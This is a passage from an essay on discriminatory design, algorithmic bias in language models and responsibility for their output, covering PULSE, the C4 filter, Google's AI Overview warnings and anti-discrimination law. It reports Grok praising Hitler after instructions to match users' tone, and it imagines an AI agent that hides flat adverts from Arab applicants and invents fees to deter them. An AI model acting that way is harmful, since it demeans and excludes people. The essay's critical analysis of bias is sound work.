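If Moses had no racist motive, his bridges are no longer an example of deliberate prejudice built into a structure. But Winner also made a second claim, which doesn't depend on bad intent. He pointed out that buildings, buses and pavements had long shut out disabled people, mostly because nobody had thought about them. In his view, the most important cases go beyond the categories of "intended" and "unintended", because earlier decisions already favour some people.

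American motorways are another example. Campanella told Newsday (*Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*) that planners who had to buy land in a city chose the cheapest land, which tended to be where poor people lived, "often immigrants, often people of color". A planner could do this without knowing anyone's race.

Joerges has a second objection, and it applies to unintended exclusion as well. As long as the ban on buses was in force, raising every bridge on the parkway would not have let a single bus through. What a structure does to people depends on the rules and circumstances around it, so anyone who calls a design discriminatory needs evidence of its effects where people actually use it. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, seems less concerned with the details. "Whatever one thinks of Robert Moses's bridges", he writes, they can inspire people to look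 for other examples. (He also moves the bridges to the Long Island Expressway, a different road.)

*Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), by the philosopher Catherine Stinson, describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020, but did not hire enough teachers in time. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Alphabetical order therefore worked as a proxy for race. In American census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

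Stinson once supervised a university exam in a hall reserved for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. They had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, so the sorting didn't disadvantage them. The boards' design did disadvantage a group, because it combined alphabetical sorting with a shortage of teachers.

### Where unintended bias comes from

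In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of bias in software. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers. For example, a British program that applied the Nationality Act of 1981 reproduced the Act's rule that a man was the father of only his legitimate children, while a woman was the mother of all hers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine or from the way programmers turn human concepts into code, as when a small screen hides some of the options. Emergent bias appears when the users differ from those the designers expected, as when a machine gives written instructions to people who can't read.

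One fault can have all three sources. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, an app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them so that a city could repair its roads. Richer areas had more smartphones and therefore sent more reports. The inequality already existed, the app depended on particular technology, and its designers had misjudged who would be able to use it. Stinson concludes that it is more useful to ask separately where in a system the bias arises and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Knowing that a programmer had good intentions doesn't fully answer either question, and it barely helps with the first.

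The sociologist Ruha Benjamin focuses more on why designers keep misjudging the same people. *Race After Technology* (2019) describes the "New Jim Code", named after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. Benjamin uses the term for new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but that people regard as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past. In her account, a discriminatory design can rank people openly, but it can also result from ignoring social divisions or even from trying to fix them. Designers who hate no one can still produce such a design by treating their own circumstances as normal.

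In one of Benjamin's examples, a user reported that Google Maps had read "Malcolm X Boulevard" aloud as "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", and concluded that no Black engineers worked there. The program presumably had a sensible rule for Roman numerals, but Benjamin treats such glitches as evidence of how a system works and whom its makers had in mind, rather than as accidents to fix and forget.

This is a good reason to investigate a glitch, but one mistake is weak evidence. A program with that rule would presumably misread anyone's name if it contained an X. Google's warning about a person from Virginia Beach was also a glitch, and it probably isn't evidence of Google's view of Virginians. Benjamin's argument is stronger where the errors follow a social pattern. She also discusses the 2016 Beauty.AI contest, in which programs judged photographs of about 6,000 people from more than 100 countries,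 and nearly all of the 44 winners were white.

### Bias without a prejudiced rule

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that a program can be biased against a group without containing any representation of the prejudice. She illustrates this with a very simple learning method called k-nearest neighbours. To classify something new, the program finds the k most similar examples in its records and takes a majority vote among them. For instance, it can tell skis from snowboards by comparing their length and width.

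Suppose the records instead contain people's ages and whether they are good with computers. A new person is 70, k is 5, and the nearest people in the records are 66, 68, 71, 73 and 75. If all of them except the 68-year-old are bad with computers, the vote is four to one and the program classifies the new person as bad with computers. Nobody wrote a rule about old people, and the code only subtracts ages and counts votes, as it would with the widths of snowboards. But the program behaves as if it contained the stereotype that old people are bad with computers, which Johnson calls a "truly implicit" bias.

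She thinks that people can be biased in the same way. A woman who sincerely believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone else may still rush to help her elderly colleague Jan join a video call. The woman may have an unconscious belief about old people, or she may just be comparing Jan with people she remembers.

If Johnson is right, finding no prejudice in a program's code proves very little. The argument applies even more clearly to a language model, whose associations are spread across billions of numbers. But she uses "bias" neutrally, for any assumption that helps a system go beyond its evidence. For example, a robot's useful assumption that light comes from above is a bias in her sense. She has therefore shown that a program can treat a group differently without representing any prejudice, but she hasn't shown when that treatment is discriminatory.

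### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

On 20 June 2020, a picture from PULSE, a program developed at Duke University, began to circulate on Twitter. PULSE takes a blurred photograph and searches for a sharp face that, when blurred, would match it. Given a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, it produced the face of a white man. One professor tweeted that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI" (Synced, 2020). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied the next day that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased" (tweet reproduced in The Gradient). He added that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

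Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that LeCun was reducing the problem to data. She had argued in a tutorial that "Fairness is about society as well", and that engineers could not shy away from this, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. Shortly before leaving Twitter, LeCun said in a 17-tweet thread that data was the cause of the bias in PULSE, but that he had not meant to blame data alone for bias in general.

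The evidence about PULSE partly supports both LeCun and Gebru. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, the program's makers also blamed unbalanced training data, and after they trained the system on more diverse pictures, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces, including more that were not white, from the same blurred photo of Obama and the same underlying face model. According to the AI Incident Database, he changed only the search, starting it from different random points. So the existing data had not made a white face the only possible result. LeCun's Senegal example also supports Gebru, because it shows that whoever picks a data set decides whom the program will suit.

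A design can fail a minority even if its data are accurate. Stinson describes a standard method of sorting data into clusters that can treat a small group as outliers because it minimises total distance. The same can happen with clothes. Suppose a firm can make a coat in only two lengths. Of its customers, 50 need a 60 cm coat, 50 need 70 cm and 5 need 80 cm. If it makes coats of 60 and 70 cm, the total misfit is 5 × 10 = 50 cm, all of it for the five who need the longest coat. If it makes coats of 65 and 80 cm, those five get a perfect fit, but the total rises to 100 × 5 = 500 cm. A firm that minimises the total will choose 60 and 70. If it gave the average misfit of the five the same weight as that of the other 100, it would make an 80 cm coat. The measurements are the same under both rules, so the difference comes entirely from what the firm chose to minimise.

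Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, makes a similar argument about programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. A program that labels more people as dangerous will catch more future offenders, but it will also mislabel more people who would never have reoffended. Data can help estimate how many mistakes of each kind a program will make, but somebody still has to decide which kind is worse.

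### The choices behind a language model

Nobody chooses the individual associations in a language model, but its developers make at least five kinds of choice that affect them:

- They choose the sources of the training text, and so whose writing the model learns from.
- They filter that text to remove duplicates, gibberish and material they consider unsuitable.
- They hire people to rate the model's answers and tell them what a good answer looks like.
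- They write hidden instructions, which can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as Google's attempt to diversify its pictures did in 2024.
- They decide which groups and languages to test before release, and which results are bad enough to delay it.

The best-documented of these choices is a filter that Google researchers used in 2019 when they compiled the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from a snapshot of the web. They removed every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400 "dirty" or "naughty" words. Staff at the picture agency Shutterstock had written the list to keep such words out of search suggestions. The filter was a reasonable precaution, since few people want a model trained on pornography.

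In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the pages the filter had removed. Only about 31% of the excluded pages in their sample fell into mainly sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science or politics. Pages that mentioned lesbian, gay or bisexual people were especially likely to be removed. In the samples of these that the researchers read, 22% of pages with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A program had guessed the dialects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

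The choice of source, however, did more than the filter to make African American English rare in C4. It made up only 0.07% of the remaining pages, and if the removal rates are right, restoring everything the word list had excluded would have raised that to about 0.11%. Dodge and colleagues examined the text rather than models trained on it, so they did not measure how the missing pages affected any model's associations, but a model can hardly learn that gay people have ordinary lives from pages excluded from its training data.

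### Grok and the instruction to offend

Elon Musk's company xAI came closer to inviting offence than the designers of C4's filter, who wanted to prevent it. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it deleted that instruction the same day.

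Four days later xAI apologised and gave a fuller explanation. It said an update had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok had echoed extremist posts instead of refusing to join in.

This case falls between intended and unintended. None of the published instructions mentioned Jews, and there is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted the bot to praise Hitler. The antisemitism must have come from the training text, users' posts or both. But the company did want a bot that was willing to offend some people, even if the bot ended up offending others. It also had reason to expect trouble. In May 2025 Grok had brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its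 instructions. Nine years earlier, as Johnson recalls, Microsoft's chatbot Tay had learned from Twitter users to endorse Nazi ideology, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

If xAI's account is correct, the posts came from a design that was discriminatory even though nobody planned it to be. An instruction to match users' tone makes a chatbot as hostile as the people who talk to it, and some of those people on X are openly antisemitic, so the chatbot could produce insults that the company never wrote.

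### Does everything then count as discriminatory design?

Almost any object suits some people better than others. Joerges quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour as saying that automatic door closers discriminate against very small people, very old people and anyone carrying packages. Latour was partly joking, and noted that a millionaire with his arms full has the same trouble. If every unequal effect makes a design discriminatory, the door closer belongs in the same category as a segregated waiting room, and the word "discriminatory" no longer helps anyone decide what to change.

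The philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner use a narrower term, "oppressive things". As Stinson explains, such a thing must be biased in the same direction as an existing system of oppression, result from that system and help to keep it going. These conditions exclude the millionaire's packages. They include soap dispensers that work by reflected light and fail to detect dark skin, if the makers overlooked dark-skinned users because of racism in society. Stinson says only that racism is the likely cause, and outsiders can rarely prove where an oversight came from, so a practical limit should depend on things that people can check.

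One possible test is foreseeability, under which an unequal effect counts as discriminatory design only if a competent designer would have expected it. This would excuse Google for the Virginia Beach warning and might excuse the Toronto school boards, whose mistake Stinson calls "unforeseen (but perhaps predictable)". But what designers foresee depends on whom they know. A team that has never met a child called Zhang is less likely to think about children whose names come late in the alphabet, and its ignorance should not make the design any fairer. For language models, whether an effect was foreseeable also depends on how precisely one describes it. Developers have known since at least 2017 that programs learn prejudices from text, but no one could have predicted the particular advice about a Nigerian and bank details.

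Another possible limit is to call a design discriminatory only if the designers could have served the same purpose about as well with less disadvantage to the group. The Toronto boards could have drawn lots to decide which classes got teachers first. Developers can use C4 without the word filter, because the Allen Institute for AI has published a version without it. This test depends on the design rather than on what anyone was thinking, so it works even where nobody foresaw the effect. However, someone has to judge how much less well an alternative can serve the purpose and still count.

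In 2020 the British authorities cancelled school-leaving exams and used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades. Stinson reports that if no pupil from a school had ever received the top grade, the algorithm could not award it to anyone there. The obvious alternative was to accept the teachers' grades, but these were usually a little higher than exam results. Someone had to decide whether slightly generous grades were worse than capping the grades of the best pupils at poor schools.

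There may be no unbiased alternative for some purposes. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) argues that harmful biases follow from the way such models work. It measures bias by how little new evidence changes a prior disposition. By this standard, a search assistant is badly biased if it still recommends calling the police after being told that a Moroccan neighbour has come round to help paint the kitchen. Even if every language model has some bias of this kind, a company can choose not to use one for advice about strangers. It would often be enough to show a list of web pages or ask what the user wants.

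The last possible limit is to call a design discriminatory only if its makers learn of the effect and keep it anyway. This is the easiest test to apply, because complaints and replies are dated. Noble's argument that a company is responsible for how it has designed its platform, which she repeated to Digital Trends' *Can an algorithm be racist?*, is hardest to reject once the company knows what the platform is doing. But xAI would pass this test, because it changed Grok's instructions within a day or so. The test also gives makers a reason not to look for problems, and it favours groups that can attract publicity. For the children who had already missed two weeks of school, only further delay would count as discrimination.

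The best test of whether a design is discriminatory is whether a better alternative was available. What its makers foresaw and how they responded to complaints bear mainly on whether they were negligent or worse. If foresight also determined whether the design was discriminatory, a design would be less discriminatory the less its makers knew, even though the people it disadvantaged would be no better off. By this test, Google's August warnings were discriminatory for many of the nationalities involved. Google replaced them with neutral answers within days, and removing the police number took nothing useful away from a person alone with an Algerian.

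## Can a language model intend anything, and who answers for what it says?

The August warnings could be discriminatory even if nobody at Google wanted them to be. A language model might have intentions of its own, since it can follow instructions, plan a journey and argue for a conclusion, and people who do these things have intentions. In that case, the model might have meant to insult Moroccans even though no person did. Otherwise, nobody meant the warnings, and it is harder to say who should answer for them.

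### Text that nobody meant

People usually understand each other by guessing what the speaker believes and wants. If a guest remarks that the room is cold, her host closes the window because he has worked out why she mentioned it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that text from a language model has no such "communicative intent" behind it, because the model has learned which words go together but its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers look for a meaning anyway, as they would with any author, and supply it themselves. The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

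Bender and colleagues think a language model's lack of intent makes its text more dangerous, because readers assume that somebody meant it and will answer for it. They give the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him over a threat that neither he nor the software had intended.

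Their claim about training fits the models of 2021 better than later ones. GPT-3, their main example, had learned only to predict text. Later models are also trained on people's preferences, which is at least closer to practice with a listener. The claim that a model of language can have no model of the world also rested on theory rather than experiment.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further, arguing that words often need specific intentions to have a definite meaning. If a friend suggests meeting at the bank, for example, her intention decides whether she means the riverbank or the building. The paper responds to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who think a speaker needs at most a very slight intention, such as a general one to take part in a community's language. This dispute matters less for the August warnings, since an instruction to call the police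 about a Moroccan is hardly ambiguous. A frightened reader will act on its ordinary English meaning even if the model meant nothing by it.

In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, not doing something on purpose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words have intentionality because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview adds that even if this is right, it does not follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. A model's warning can be about Moroccans even if the model has no purpose concerning them. The overview finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

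### Judging a model by its behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view of minds. Someone playing against a chess computer can best predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. In Dennett's view, a system has such goals and beliefs if assuming them reliably predicts what it does, and nothing further is required inside it. Other philosophers require an internal structure that represents what the system believes.

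Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn an idea like Dennett's into a test. They infer a single number from a model's outputs, treat it as the strength of a belief, and check whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. For instance, a model that rates rain as very likely should also recommend an umbrella. They found that describing models this way is useful for highly capable ones, and more capable models were generally more predictable. This is good evidence against the view that it is always a mistake to talk about a model's beliefs. But beliefs are not intentions, since a person can believe that a remark will hurt someone without wanting it to.

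A belief that certain groups are dangerous would not have predicted the August answers very well. Islam Channel reports that the answer about being alone with a Muslim recommended calling 911 in an emergency but also told users to treat the person with "standard human respect". In Facta's Italian tests, nearly all the warnings disappeared when the user wrote as a man alone with a woman. GPT-3.5 was similarly inconsistent about African Americans and speakers of their dialect. People can be just as inconsistent about race, but an observer would predict these models' answers better by learning which phrases trigger which words.

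*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's approach but gives two reasons why it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. "I'm alone with an African" could be the first line of a thriller, and the model may have answered as an emergency operator would in such a story.

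A similar test works for intentions, because someone with a goal looks for another route when the first is blocked. A landlord who wants no Arab tenants and is caught hiding his flats may start demanding larger deposits from people with Arabic names instead. No one has reported anything comparable from Google's model. After the repairs, its answers became neutral for many nationalities, and the warnings that remained in Italian look like ones the repairs missed, not a new attempt to reach the same end. So even Dennett's permissive standard gives no good reason to think that the model intended to demean anyone.

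A model could meet that standard in other circumstances. Suppose the landlord tells an AI agent to keep Arabs out of his building. The agent hides the advertisements from them, and when one applicant finds a flat anyway, it invents a fee to deter them. The best way to predict its next step is to assume that it wants to keep Arabs out. But the landlord gave it that goal, and he would be no less to blame if the agent shared it.

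### Can there be an insult without a speaker?

A parrot that repeats a slur has not insulted anyone, because it doesn't know what the word means. Its owner may have, if he taught it the word, or if he heard the parrot say it and then hung the cage in his shop window where passers-by would hear.

A newspaper that quotes a politician's insult tells its readers whose words they are, and has to defend only its decision to print them. Google used a similar defence in July 2026, when it blamed websites for the answer about white and black doctors. The defence is weak for AI Overviews, which combine material from several pages without marking whose view is whose. A Munich court had rejected a similar defence that May, in a case about false claims against publishers (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court found that the Overview had rearranged its sources into a new account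 and contained claims that were in none of the cited pages.

A form letter is a closer comparison. Suppose a bank's computer sends every customer born in Morocco a letter saying that staff will meet them only in pairs "for safety". The employee who drafted the letter has left, and nobody at the bank has heard of Karim, the imaginary Moroccan tenant, before it reaches him. He would still be right to say that the bank had insulted him. The bank set up the letters to be sent on its behalf, so their contents count as its own words even if nobody there had him in mind.

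A chatbot's answers resemble the form letter because a company offers them to the public under its own name. They differ because nobody at the company has drafted or approved the particular sentence, which makes it less likely that anyone there holds Karim in contempt. But the company chose to give answers that nobody there had read, so it could hardly disown them, just as a bank that let a computer compose its letters could hardly tell Karim that they were not from the bank.

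According to the magazine Security Management, the Munich court also held that free-speech protection does not cover AI statements, since an algorithm produces them and they are not a person's opinion. The court therefore held Google responsible for the words without treating them as anyone's view. Similarly, a bank can be responsible for a form letter saying it "values your custom" even if no employee has any feelings about the customer.

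Bender and colleagues suggest distinguishing real communication from generated text by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. But accountability is a better test of whether somebody vouches for the words than of whether anyone intended them, because either accountability or intent can exist without the other. A five-year-old who calls his aunt fat may fully intend to insult her, although nobody would hold him to account as they would an adult. And a bank is accountable for a letter it sends even if nobody there meant it.

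In some cases there may be no speaker. If a woman runs a freely available model on her own laptop and it produces a slur against her, the words may upset her, but probably no one has addressed her. The developer may still be at fault for releasing a model that does this. An insult can exist without anyone meaning it, but it seems to require someone on whose behalf the words are issued. Expressive harm also seems to require this, because it depends on conduct that expresses an attitude.

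### What "racist" can mean when said of a model

Tangermann and Christian described Google's advice as racist, which leaves open whether the model itself was. The word can refer to an attitude, such as contempt for a group. No one has shown that a language model has such an attitude, so people should not call models racist in this sense. Using the word only in this sense keeps it a strong accusation against people, who can be ashamed and change their minds. But it also makes it easy to dismiss complaints about a model's output by pointing out that software has no feelings.

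The word "racist" can instead refer to a disposition. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a model is racist if it tends to give demeaning answers about a racial group, even before anybody has read one. Anyone who makes this claim has to state the conditions, since almost any glass will break under a hammer, and almost any model might write a bigot's lines for a novel if asked. The disposition matters most when it shows up in ordinary use.

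Finally, people may call a system racist because of its effects. A voice assistant that never says anything offensive would qualify if it couldn't understand Nigerian accents and Nigerian customers waited longer for help as a result. This usage draws attention to losses that a search for insulting words would miss, but it makes the description depend on things outside the model. The same assistant would no longer count as racist if the company hired enough human operators to eliminate the extra wait.

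The sense of disposition suits language models best, because people can measure a disposition and developers can try to change it. The main danger is that listeners will hear an accusation about attitude. A company might welcome that misunderstanding, since "the model was racist" can make the model sound like a bad employee whom nobody could have supervised.

### The responsibility gap

If the model can't be blamed, somebody else may have to be, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. By this principle, someone is usually responsible for the harm an ordinary product causes. A person who burns down his house with a candle that works normally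 is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The people using the lift did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings while running. An engineer could not have found the problem by reading its program. Such a machine also has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up machines like this, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

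The argument partly fits language models. Nobody chose the association between Nigerians and bank fraud, and nobody could have found it by reading through a model's billions of numbers. But developers usually finish training a model before releasing it, so it does not rewrite itself between users as the lift did. They can test the same model that the public will use, although the web pages it draws on may change.

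### What a careful company could have known

A dog owner may be negligent if he lets an untrained dog run loose among children, even if he can't predict whom it will bite or when. He only needs to foresee the kind of harm. Likewise, a developer can look for prejudices about nationalities without knowing which ones it will find.

Testing does not have to be expensive. If a warning appears in one answer out of 100, running the same search about 300 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Doing this for 45 nationalities takes about 13,500 searches, which a program could run overnight. These statistics do not guarantee how a machine will behave in a particular case, and Matthias dismisses them for that reason. But a company that could have discovered the rate overnight and did not cannot claim that the harm was beyond anyone's control.

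The harder task is to think of the phrase "I'm alone with". Bender and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines before release that its product has failed and works backwards to find out why. Google also had clues. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reports that in May Google's system took a search for the word "ignore" as a command, which Google's head of search confirmed. By June, Mehta had described the answer that seemed flirtatious. A team that knew the system was mistaking searches for personal messages could reasonably have asked how it would reply to personal messages about other people.

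In May 2024, Google received complaints about an AI Overview that called Barack Obama the first Muslim American president. Google responded that many of the odd answers came from "uncommon queries" (Channels TV, 2024). It gave the example of "How many rocks should I eat?", which hardly anyone had searched for before the answer became famous and which few serious web pages addressed. This fairly explains why testers miss things, but Google could have shown only links when it had little information to draw on, so it remains responsible for choosing to answer.

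Together, these clues make a reasonable case that Google was negligent about the August warnings, but they don't prove it. None of them concerned warnings about nationalities, and outsiders don't know what Google tested. It may have checked thousands of phrases about foreigners and missed this one.

### Answering for a product

The gap looks smaller if control over a product is enough for responsibility. According to Vetrugno, the Munich court held that Google must answer for its AI Overviews because it had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. Matthias also starts from control but reaches the opposite conclusion, because he means control over the machine's particular action. Google controlled whether a machine would write such sentences at all, even though nobody there controlled the one about the publishers. The court also noted that people could already navigate the web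 using links.

The court also reasoned that treating the answers like ordinary search results would leave the victims of machine-made falsehoods with no legal remedy, according to PPC Land, which covers the marketing industry. This is a good reason to make somebody pay, but it doesn't show that anyone behaved badly. A company that releases a product can take on a duty to apologise, explain and repair the damage, as a host might pay for a guest's coat after a shelf collapses on it. The host has that duty even if they put up the shelf with care, but blame requires something more, such as carelessness.

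A different kind of responsibility gap arises when a harm has too many contributors, each of whom can blame the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how work is spread over many people and machines that influence one another, which makes it difficult to trace a harm back to anyone.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about injustices of this sort in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find anything affordable near her work. She buys a car so she can live further away, and then can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds. The landlords and agents she deals with may all be decent people following normal rules. Young called Sandy's situation a structural injustice and argued that everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility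 to help change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply guilt for the past. It is greater for people who have more power to change things or who benefit from how they are.

Many people whose writing teaches a model to associate Moroccans with crime are in a similar position. A newspaper might name a suspect's nationality only when the suspect is foreign, because it has always done so and its readers click on those stories. No single article creates the association. On Young's account, we can give the newspaper a reason to reconsider this habit without accusing it of causing the warning about Karim.

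Her account is less satisfying as a reply to Karim, because if thousands of people share the responsibility, the company that showed the warning may escape blame. Young avoided part of this problem by keeping ordinary blame for identifiable wrongdoers. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also objected that people who have a duty to change something and do nothing for years eventually deserve blame for that failure, so responsibility for the future can't stay separate from guilt.

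### One warning and four parties

Google both built and ran its search assistant. Suppose instead that an archive collects web pages and a developer uses them to train a language model. A property website then licenses the model for an assistant that helps tenants. Anna tells the assistant that her new neighbour is Moroccan, and it advises her to keep her door locked. The duties might be divided like this:

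| | Before anyone complains | After a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Record what kinds of page it has collected | Help the developer trace the source |
| Developer | Test the model with many groups and languages, and warn customers about known faults | Look for related faults and tell all its customers |
| Property website | Test the questions that tenants are likely to ask | Stop the warnings at once, and correct them |
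| Anna | Not treat the answer as evidence about Karim | Not repeat it |

The archive has the lightest duty because it doesn't know what others will build. Still, Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as one can document. They cite a study that found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums and 272,000 from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. A developer with good records could decide before training whether to keep such material.

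The company running the property website knows less than the developer about how the model works, but more about how people will use it. Tenants obviously talk about their neighbours, so the company should have tested the assistant on such messages, even if the developer had no reason to think of them. It could also have limited the assistant to rent and repairs. The developer can't excuse itself by blaming the company for not checking, particularly if the developer knew of a fault and didn't disclose it. Even Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly warning buyers of its dangers.

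Google has argued that users share the task of checking answers, since "people can dig deeper and verify" (quoted in The Decoder, 2026). The Munich court rejected this defence because the answer looked complete and carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable. The defence works better for facts than for stereotypes. Anna could easily look up how many American presidents have been Muslim, but she can't look up whether Karim is dangerous. She can, however, recognise that the assistant has no information about that either. Locking her door for an evening would be credulous, but if she tells the landlord that Karim is a threat, she bears much of the blame for what follows.

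### After the complaint

Suppose Karim hears about the warning and sends a screenshot to the company that runs the website. The company need not believe him immediately, since screenshots are easy to fake, but it can repeat the search. If it doesn't, it is now reckless, because it has been told of a serious risk and ignored it. The company has no better excuse if the complaint sits unread for a month, because it could have had somebody read it.

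Suppose the website's operator does investigate, and finds that one in 50 such messages gets a warning. If tenants send 10,000 a month, it can expect about 200 warnings. It can't predict which tenants will see them, but it is practically certain that some will. If it leaves the assistant unchanged, it acts with knowledge, even though it may not want any tenant to be afraid of a Moroccan. Matthias's argument no longer helps it, because it can prevent the harm without predicting any particular answer.

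A complaint also gives a company reason to check for similar faults that nobody has reported yet. After confirming the warning about Moroccans, the company running the website would be reckless not to try "Algerian" or test the site's Italian version. It would be harsher to blame the company for missing an unrelated fault, such as bad advice about tenants who use wheelchairs. Google was in a similar position when it admitted on 20 August that its results for "these types of searches" were wrong, because the admission covered more than the few phrases in the screenshots.

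Retraining the model could take the developer months, and it would be unfair to blame the website for that delay. But the website can switch off answers about neighbours the same afternoon, and waiting for the developer does not justify leaving them on. If the website tells Anna that the warning was a mistake and she repeats it to the landlord anyway, she can no longer say that the assistant misled her.

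## Does the law require intent?

Under the US Constitution and one branch of American employment law, people who complain of discrimination have to show that it was deliberate. An American court might therefore find that a company did not discriminate, even if it left a biased assistant running after a complaint and knew what would happen. A second branch of employment law is based on effects. Since 2025 the federal government has tried to move this branch closer to requiring intent, while several states and the European Union have kept rules that do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

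### Two American rules

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black workers to the lowest-paid department. It then required a high school diploma or a pass in general intelligence tests for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, because neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well. The Court said Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group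 without adequate justification.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, the Court decided that the Constitution does not contain the same rule. Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants. The justices held that a law that affects more people of one race does not violate the guarantee of equal protection unless somebody had a discriminatory purpose. They feared that courts would otherwise have to question a wide range of taxes, welfare rules and licences that burden the poor more heavily.

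Under the *Davis* rule, knowing that a law will disadvantage a group is not enough to show discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for public jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and its legislators could hardly have missed the effect on women. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld the law because it found no proof that legislators had chosen it even partly because of that effect, rather than merely in spite of it. Lawrence wrote his essay on unconscious racism to attack the *Davis* rule. The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so the rule would apply to a police force that used a biased model but not to Google.

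Title VII also forbids disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected trait. This requires intent but not hostility. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the Los Angeles water department for making women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The department's statistics were right and it was not hostile to women, but it had openly set contributions by sex. A developer who feeds applicants' sex into a hiring program to sharpen its predictions would be in much the same legal position.

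A learned association is harder to classify. Suppose a language model scores the same CV lower under the name Latanya than under the name Jill. Title VII bans decisions made "because of" race, and changing the name changes the decision, so one could call this disparate treatment even though nobody planned it. But courts generally look for a person who intended the difference, so most applicants would have to claim disparate impact instead.

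Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served the same purpose with less impact.

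### How large a difference counts?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined three other federal bodies in 1978 in issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. These contain a rule of thumb for the first step. One divides the pass rate of the group in question by the pass rate of the most successful group. If 60% of men and 42% of women pass a test, the ratio is

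0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7

Agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, so this test would need a justification. The imaginary hiring program that learned to avoid career gaps would need one too, because it put forward 95 of 100 men and 60 of 100 equally qualified women, a ratio of 0.63.

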